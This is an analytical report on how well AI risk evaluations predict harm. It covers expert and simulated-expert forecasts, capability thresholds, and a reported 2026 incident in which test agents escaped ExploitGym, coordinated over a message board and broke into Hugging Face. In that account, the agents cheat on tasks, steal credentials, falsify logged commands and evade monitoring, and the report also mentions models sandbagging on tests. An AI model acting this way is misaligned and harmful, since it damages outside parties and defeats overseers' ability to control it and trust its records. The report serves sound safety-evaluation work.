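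Jackson and colleagues' paper on Bayesian networks lists Cooke's method among several that could supply the networks' figures. Suitable test questions are hard to find. Asking experts to predict unpublished trial results would be a good test of whether they understand how AI affects novices in a laboratory. But no question with a known answer closely resembles asking how many people would attempt a biological attack, and an expert who is good at predicting trial results may be no good at estimating that number.

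### How experts have done so far

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Testing with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, months after the survey.

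The experts misjudged the link that was easiest to observe, a test score. The estimated rise in risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is much harder to check. Even at the higher rate, rejecting the estimate at the usual 5 per cent level would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.

Different experts and forecasters erred in the opposite direction about the 2025 laboratory trial, expecting a clear benefit that did not appear. Together, the two cases suggest that experts expected high scores too late and assumed too readily that such scores would help people in practice. The two errors would partly cancel in an estimate of total risk, but two surveys are too few to rely on that. These errors are a reason to ask experts about each link separately, so that each answer can be corrected when evidence arrives.

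### Simulated experts and circularity

SaferAI could not recruit enough people for all nine models, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, which the human panel also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70 per cent too low would understate the total risk by a factor of 37. The human panel did predict much larger increases in risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

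The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because one model played all five, so their opinions were largely not independent. The human experts became more uncertain as they considered more capable AI, while the simulated experts showed no such pattern.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which such panels' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and had a positive bias. The workshop report describes as promising more recent work that found high correlations, but highly correlated estimates could still all be ten times too low.

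A deeper objection is that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular. The estimator may share blind spots with the model being assessed because their training is similar. It may also detect how its answers will be used and understate a risk, as some models underperform on tests that could lead to restrictions.

Cooke's method offers a partial answer, because a language model can easily answer thousands of questions with known answers. The questions would have to be about events after its training, or it might have memorized the results. This test could reveal ordinary bias and overconfidence, but it could not detect a model that answers harmless questions honestly and slants its answers only when the subject is AI risk. To detect that, evaluators would need to have human experts estimate at least a sample of the same parameters, as SaferAI did for one scenario.

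### False precision

The oldest complaint about such models is that they make guesses look like measurements. AI evaluation already has this problem with much simpler numbers. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. Some wrongly present this share as a probability of unsafe behaviour. A model that fails 2 per cent of a benchmark's chosen prompts does not therefore have a 2 per cent chance of causing harm in use. When Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of how often such requests occur in practice, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in estimated risk.

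Defenders of risk models reply that a decision relies on a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose that safeguards would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage. They are worth their cost if the yearly chance of the attack is above 0.4 per cent. A developer that declines them is acting as if the chance were lower, or as if damage to other people mattered less than its own costs. Murray and colleagues argue for publishing specific numbers because others can then dispute them, and experts can find exactly where they disagree.

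The reply is a good argument against refusing to estimate, but it does not show that an estimate is accurate enough to rely on. *Toward Risk Thresholds* argues that giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number prevents false precision. The Reactor Safety Study also gave ranges, and its reviewers mainly complained that the ranges were far too narrow. A range protects against overconfidence only if it also reflects missing pathways and shared errors, which are hard to quantify.

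The precision a model needs depends on its use. A company choosing between two defences can act on the model's ranking even if both estimates are ten times too high. A rule-out requires the upper end of the model's range to be below the limit. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for the ransomware scenario, SaferAI's most likely result would be about a fifth of that, but the upper end of its range would be more than three times the limit, so the model could not support a rule-out.

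## What the first real cyber incidents can and cannot calibrate

Hacking is the one domain where analysts can begin to compare predictions with events, because people attack computer systems every day and both sides keep logs. None of the recorded incidents involving AI has been a catastrophe, but they can help analysts check two of the earlier steps between a test score and harm: whether a model that scores well can break into a real system, and whether it, or someone using it, will try.

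### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a real program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

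| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, agents that cannot reach files they need start leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. Some reach the internet. |
| 26–27 June | Agents running ExploitGym gain administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The store fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover that agents had taken it over, add restrictions and resume cyber testing. |
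| 8–9 July | Agents build a new message board and use a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials on the public web and break into the company's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to trace the attack to its own models, and it says so publicly. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They also used an account on a second service and the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

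OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it never intended to release. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had worked out and got a Hugging Face machine to run its code, but its attempts to go further failed.

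OpenAI also invited METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that within hours of setting up the message board they already had a way to generate the answer to any task. The agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

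### What the tests had measured

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, Google's browser engine and the Linux kernel. With standard defences switched off and two hours for each task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 (17 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13 per cent). GPT-5.4, the previous version, had solved 54. Turning the defences on reduced success substantially but not to zero.

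These scores cover only one of the skills the intrusion required. The agents also had to find unknown flaws and move through an unfamiliar network. OpenAI's assessment of Sol covered more of these skills. In a preview in June, OpenAI placed Sol below its Critical level because the model had found bugs in two browsers but had not produced a complete attack on its own "under the conditions tested". The company added that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model.

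OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) kept Sol at High, the level below Critical. A model can reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time. Sol gained partial control of some programs but never completed an attack.

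Outside testers found considerable ability too. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. It judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside them. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reported that Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges in a suite built on current real products, but found and exploited serious unknown flaws in several of them.

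The published test results therefore indicated much of the ability that the intrusion revealed. It is harder to say whether the tests missed a Critical ability. OpenAI later said the agents had attacked "hardened production environments". Part of its definition of Critical covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets by a model given only a broad goal, and nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI again rated an updated version of Sol as High in August. That rating is defensible because Sol played a modest part in the intrusion, and the system card did not cover the research model that carried out most of it. For the same reason, the incident is a poor test of Sol's rating.

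The intrusion exposes a weakness in ExploitGym, which scores each agent alone on one task. In the intrusion, agents divided up the work, and some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. METR judged that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones alone.

ExploitGym's scoring rules also hide the behaviour that turned out to matter most, which was escaping the test. An attempt succeeds only if the agent retrieves a hidden code and a second AI agent confirms that it used the intended flaw. An agent that escapes and gets the code another way should therefore score zero, the same as one that achieves nothing. The system card describes the second agent's check, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI did not use it in the runs that led to the attack. If the published runs also lacked it, some of their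 successes may have been cheating.

### Ability and behaviour

OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe a model's capability, not its propensity, which is how readily it does something dangerous without being asked. A model can have a lot of one and little of the other.

Evidence about propensity existed before the attack. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also made Sol's ability harder to measure. METR estimates the task length, in hours of human work, at which a model fails half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

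METR still regarded capability as the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared the misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. One day later, OpenAI's staff received the alert about agents using the message board and let the run continue.

The system card contained similar signs. OpenAI forecast that Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, though still at a low rate. In one recorded case, Sol searched for stored credentials and moved them to another machine without permission. The published evidence pointed to cheating and unauthorized use of credentials, but not to hundreds of agents cooperating for days. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports having expected a few agents to break out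 separately and try to steal answers.

A low average rate was less reassuring than it sounded. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would set up a way to coordinate an escape. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent.

One agent may be enough to start an attack, because others can join. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

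The test itself encouraged the behaviour. No model in OpenAI's evaluations has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and some may be impossible. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Persistence can also raise capability scores. In the original ExploitGym results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Training a model not to give up can therefore improve its test score and also make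 it more likely to leave the test environment.

OpenAI built an evaluation of models' propensity to compromise outside systems only after the incident. In preliminary experiments, models did this less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents. This omission is unfortunate because the instructions given to a model clearly matter.

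### Attacks by people

When a person directs an attack, that person supplies the motive, so the model's capability and safeguards matter more than its propensity to act unasked. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organizations in September 2025. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then an operator reviewed the result for two to ten minutes.

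Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five in 30 attempts, the success rate was 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 35 per cent. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

The campaign is strong evidence that Claude could carry out much of a real attack. It does not show how much Claude added, because a well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organizations without AI, though more slowly. Anthropic also did not say which version of Claude the group used, so outsiders cannot match the campaign to a particular model's capability assessment.

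Criminals have used AI as well. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case in which Google believed attackers had used AI to develop a working attack on a previously unknown flaw. The attackers planned to use it widely. Google says its discovery may have prevented this, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers' own errors probably interfered too. The case confirms that AI can help with a step that ExploitGym tests, but it cannot confirm or refute a particular rating because Google's finding does not compare models.

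Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations (CyberScoop). Anthropic describes the published cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found, not as typical misuse (Associated Press, via WDBO). The cases show what some attackers attempt, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

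### What calibration would require

Checking whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance to events that happen 20 per cent of the time, an analyst would need about 85 such forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error.

A single event can still favour one forecaster over another. If one had given an escape like July's a 1 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, the event would multiply the odds in favour of the second by 20. But a High rating gives no probability, and almost any attack is compatible with it. A developer could make its ratings testable by also recording probabilities, such as the chance that a model will break out of its test environment within six months.

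| What calibration needs | Hugging Face intrusion | Reports of human misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction recorded in advance | A rating for Sol, with no probability | Hard to identify if the report names no model version |
| Counts of attempts and failures | Detailed but incomplete logs | Mostly selected cases |
| Attribution to a model | Clear once two companies compared evidence | Clearest when the developer sees its own model in use |
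| A consistent measure of harm | Machines controlled and repositories copied | Targets, accounts or confirmed intrusions |

Counting attempts is difficult even with good logs. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions by the agents. The agents built on one another's discoveries, so for estimating how often such intrusions succeed, these actions are closer to a single attempt than to 17,613 independent ones.

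The logs need interpretation. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. In around 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries by running a different command from the one recorded. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

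Attribution of the attack nearly failed. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used an open model on its own machines. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. If the attacker had been a criminal using a downloaded model, no developer would have had logs to match to the attack.

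Harm is hard to compare across incidents. An analyst can count the machines an attacker controlled, but the harm from espionage comes from what someone later does with the stolen information. A score that predicts the number of intrusions may still be poor at predicting how much harm they cause.

People can also draw very different conclusions from the same event. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that happened only because impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. Cotra thinks it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. The incident alone cannot show which view is right, because we cannot tell from it how often those conditions will coincide again or how much further a more capable model would go.

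### How selective reporting distorts the record

Suppose that a fraction *p* of attacks succeed, and that investigators report a fraction *a* of the successes and a fraction *b* of the failures. The success rate in the reported cases is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If 2 per cent of attacks succeed, and a company publishes half of the successes but only 1 per cent of the failures, the reported success rate is about 50 per cent. If the company instead mainly records attempts that it blocked, and publishes half of the failures but a tenth of the successes, the reported rate is about 0.4 per cent. More reports selected in the same way would make either figure more precise but no closer to 2 per cent.

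The closest thing to a count of attackers is a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) notes that these are only some of the accounts banned in that period. Anthropic chose the accounts it had enough detail on to assess the attackers' techniques. Longer or more elaborate operations probably leave more detail, so they may be overrepresented. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers or attempts, because one group may use many accounts and make many attempts from each.

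Uneven monitoring can also make capability tests seem more predictive than they are. Suppose people use two models for 100 attacks each, and the developer watches the higher-rated model more closely, detecting 60 attacks that used it and 15 that used the other. The record would wrongly suggest that the higher-rated model was involved in four times as many attacks. This is a realistic concern. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, so a count of blocked requests could jump without any change in what attackers do.

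### Testing old predictions against later events

The GPT-5.6 system card includes a limited backtest of a method for predicting everyday misbehaviour. OpenAI takes past conversations, has a new model rewrite the last reply, and estimates how often that model will misbehave after release. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic and compared the results with the model's actual behaviour. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

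OpenAI also wanted to check the forecasts it had published before releasing GPT-5.5. It could not do so fairly because it had since changed its simulation method significantly, so the forecast rates were no longer comparable with the observed ones. OpenAI did find that serious misbehaviour in staff use of its coding agents rose by about as much as it had forecast for Sol. This is encouraging, but some of the conversations used for the forecast came from staff using an early version of Sol, so the forecast and the outcome were not fully independent.

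Even a good forecast of this kind might have missed the July attack. OpenAI sampled ordinary conversations and coding sessions, but the attack arose in a hacking test with reduced safeguards and tasks that may have been impossible. To observe anything similar beforehand, evaluators would have had to simulate many agents sharing one network.

A backtest of capability predictions could start with the 832 banned accounts. Anthropic sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack steps that SaferAI's risk models also use. Researchers could therefore check whether attackers used AI most often for the steps where those models predicted it would help most. GovTech Review reports that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. But attackers may use AI for a step without succeeding at it, and a proper test would also need cases where they tried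 AI and gave up.

### What carries over to biology

Success rates from hacking do not carry over to biological attacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried thousands of actions within days, whereas repeated attempts in a laboratory are slow and use up materials. A method that accurately predicted hacking success from test scores would therefore probably overstate how often biological attacks succeed.

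An estimate calibrated on cyber incidents could still understate the expected harm from biological attacks, because one successful attack might kill far more people than most cyberattacks could. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and replaced stolen credentials, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. There are also fewer small biological incidents to learn from.

Some lessons about testing do apply to biological evaluations. Evaluators who test one model on one biological task at a time may miss what several agents can do together, including agents that use specialized design tools. Evaluators should also read the records of failed attempts, since a model that fails a task may have done something more worrying than the task required. A biological attacker could also pose as a legitimate professional, as the attackers did in the espionage campaign.

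A model's propensity matters less when a person carries out a biological attack, because the person supplies the intention and does the physical work. It would matter more if models controlled automated laboratories and ordered materials themselves. A model that broke the rules to finish an impossible experiment would be a danger even if nobody had asked it for anything harmful. Evaluators could study this behavior now by giving agents impossible but harmless tasks in a simulated laboratory and recording which restrictions they try to bypass.

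## Setting thresholds with tests that have not been validated

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone can settle what its test scores mean. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although the company had not determined that the model needed them. Other large developers have since made similar choices.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

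Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied at the time, the company could deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far below every capability threshold, or if Anthropic had put the next level of safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need still stronger ones. An inconclusive test therefore led to safeguards, because the company had to show that the model was safe.

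According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company added classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers as they happen, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They target extended help that could take someone through a whole project, not single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run it without safeguards. Anthropic had these measures ready because, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began putting them in place early, even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

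The evidence behind the decision was suggestive. Novices wrote better plans with Opus 4 in Anthropic's uplift trial, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the model advised novices more effectively than earlier ones, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further testing put the model below the threshold. The laboratory trial that summer could not rule out more than a doubling of novices' success rate, so it was a poor basis for removing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the same protections.

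### Thresholds without a pass mark

The table shows how three companies define their lower biological threshold and what they did when unsure. It draws on *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and *BioTIER*. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Company | Threshold for help with weapons | Decision under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and kept them for later leading models |
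| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Treated GPT-5 as "High" without "definitive evidence" that it was |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Judged Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold but at a lower alert level, and took precautions |

An alert level suits a test of unknown accuracy because the developer can act before it has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold itself. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes similar levels for Anthropic, which would depend on which bottlenecks a model removes for an attacker. It points out that Anthropic took protective measures in response to both of its biological thresholds, although the company had concluded that the model met only one.

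None of these definitions includes a test score that would show whether a model meets it. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified evaluations in advance and called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024, arguing that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

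In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) explains that a team at Anthropic struggled to set numerical thresholds because it could not defend one that combined some level of hacking with some level of planning and social engineering. The team's partial solution was to measure single interactions, simulate the hundreds of thousands that a year of use would involve, and work back to a tolerable score. Duvenaud acknowledges that this still did not show exactly where to set a threshold.

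Without a pass mark, much depends on how a company words the threshold, and the wording can change. Until May 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In April, the company conceded that "many models already" met a literal reading, but said this reading missed the risk it had in mind. It then redefined CB-2 as the ability to replace the rare specialists such a project would need, and lowered the required scale of harm to that of COVID-19.

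Two weeks later, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that would have come close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. The new definition may well be better, since a threshold that many models have already passed cannot guide decisions. But a developer that redefines a threshold just as its models approach it will struggle to convince outsiders that its reasons were good.

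Outside readers have agreed with the later rule-outs but doubted the method. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes graders' estimate that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 participants' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks how high a number would have changed the answer.

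Anthropic has sometimes avoided depending on a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it said that showing a model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

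### When safeguards pay for themselves

Suppose that safeguards cost *C* a year and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a fraction *f*. If the catastrophe would cost *L* and its yearly probability without safeguards is *p*, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of *f* × *p* × *L*. They pay for themselves when

*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*).

If safeguards cost 1 unit and halve the risk of a harm that would cost 10,000 units, the break-even probability of that harm is 1 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.02 per cent (1 in 5,000). A developer can therefore justify the safeguards even if it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

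No capability test measures *p* directly. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if it does and 0.001 per cent if it doesn't. The overall yearly chance is then about 0.031 per cent, so safeguards that cost 1 unit are worthwhile before anyone runs a test.

The analyst can now choose between two tests. The weak test detects the ability in 60 per cent of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 40 per cent of those that don't. For the better test, these figures are 80 and 20 per cent. Before testing, the chance that the model has the ability is 30 per cent. A negative result lowers that chance to 22 per cent with the weak test and 10 per cent with the better one. A positive result raises it to 39 per cent with the weak test and 63 per cent with the better one.

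| Yearly cost of safeguards | Break-even chance that the model has the ability | Choice without a test | Effect of the weak test | Effect of the better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 3% | Safeguards | None | None |
| 1 unit | 19% | Safeguards | None | A negative result removes them |
| 3 units | 60% | No safeguards | None | A positive result adds them |
| 10 units | Never worthwhile | No safeguards | None | None |

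Better validation would change the choice only in the middle two rows, and its value there is limited. When safeguards cost 1 unit, a perfect test would be worth about 0.67 units a year, because it would only save the developer the cost of safeguards on a harmless model.

The results depend heavily on the assumed link between ability and harm. If a model with the ability created a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe instead of 0.1 per cent, safeguards costing 1 unit would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the model had the ability was above 2 per cent. Neither test could lower the chance of the model having the ability that far. For a developer in this position, a more accurate benchmark would be less useful than evidence about what attackers could do with the model.

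The effect of the safeguards also needs validating. If they reduced risk by 10 per cent instead of 50, the break-even probability would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 per cent. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A gap like this can make safeguards less effective without changing any capability score. Testers can look for such gaps, and try to get past the safeguards, without waiting for a catastrophe.

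### The cost of blocking too much

Safeguards can prevent useful work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions but sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months after the launch, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barred work in virology and toxicology. *BioTIER* cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

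Suppose the 3 units of cost in the table's third row consist of 1 for running the safeguards and 2 for legitimate work that they block by mistake. If the developer eliminates 85 per cent of those mistakes without weakening the protection, the total cost falls to 1.3 units and the break-even probability to 0.026 per cent. That is below the analyst's original estimate of 0.031 per cent, so the safeguards become worthwhile even without a test. A more precise filter can therefore sometimes make up for the lack of a good test. Anthropic gives vetted users a less restricted version, which also lowers the cost.

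### What the law requires of the evidence

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out a way to comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations with internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions tested), external validity and reproducibility. It also requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

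The Code calls for risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art and build on explicit scenarios of harm. Developers then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in either words or numbers. State of the art is a relative standard, so where nobody has a validated method, an unvalidated one may meet it. The Code partly compensates by requiring developers to include a safety margin in their criteria for acceptable risk, to allow for the limitations of their assessments, but it does not fix the size of that margin.

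California's SB 53 is less demanding about evidence. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines the size of a catastrophe in deaths and dollars, but it sets no minimum standard for elicitation, sample size or validity, and no numerical probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a company faces penalties for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. A developer could therefore comply while using a weak test, as long as it describes the test accurately and its framework didn't promise a better one.

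### Declaring the assumptions

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Three of these assumptions concern existing models: evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Another seven concern forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development of a high-risk system would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

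The stopping rule is much more demanding than the disclosure. Barnett and Thiergart thought that nobody could yet justify several of the assumptions, including the assumption that testers had fully elicited the capabilities of a model that might act on its own. A regulator that applied the rule strictly would have had to halt work on such systems whatever the tests found. Someone who considers that too strict could still support making developers publish the list of assumptions.

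Anthropic has since done something similar to the disclosure part of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the argument that misalignment risk is low on eight numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes. These overlap with the 2024 list, although there is no sign that the proposal prompted them.

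An inadequate justification does not automatically stop anything under Anthropic's policy. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The policy requires outside review only when a report on one of the most capable models is heavily redacted, or when a trust that helps govern the company requests it. Anthropic must also explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is the same comparison as in the arithmetic above, but it does not have to quantify either.

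### A common minimum for all companies

Even well-justified thresholds are hard to compare if every company defines its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, proposes a common minimum, which companies could exceed, and a common way of measuring it.

Its main example comes from April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing in it. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, but outsiders had no rule to check that decision against.

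Under the proposed minimum, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards. The rule applies once a model's rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a number of trials chosen in advance. It uses the lower end of a confidence interval, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards. As written, this doesn't work, because a single success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25 per cent. The rule could also miss a capable model, since one with a true success rate of 5 per cent would have a 60 per cent chance of recording no success in ten attempts. Requiring the lower limit to exceed some small positive rate would solve the first problem, and running more trials would reduce the second.

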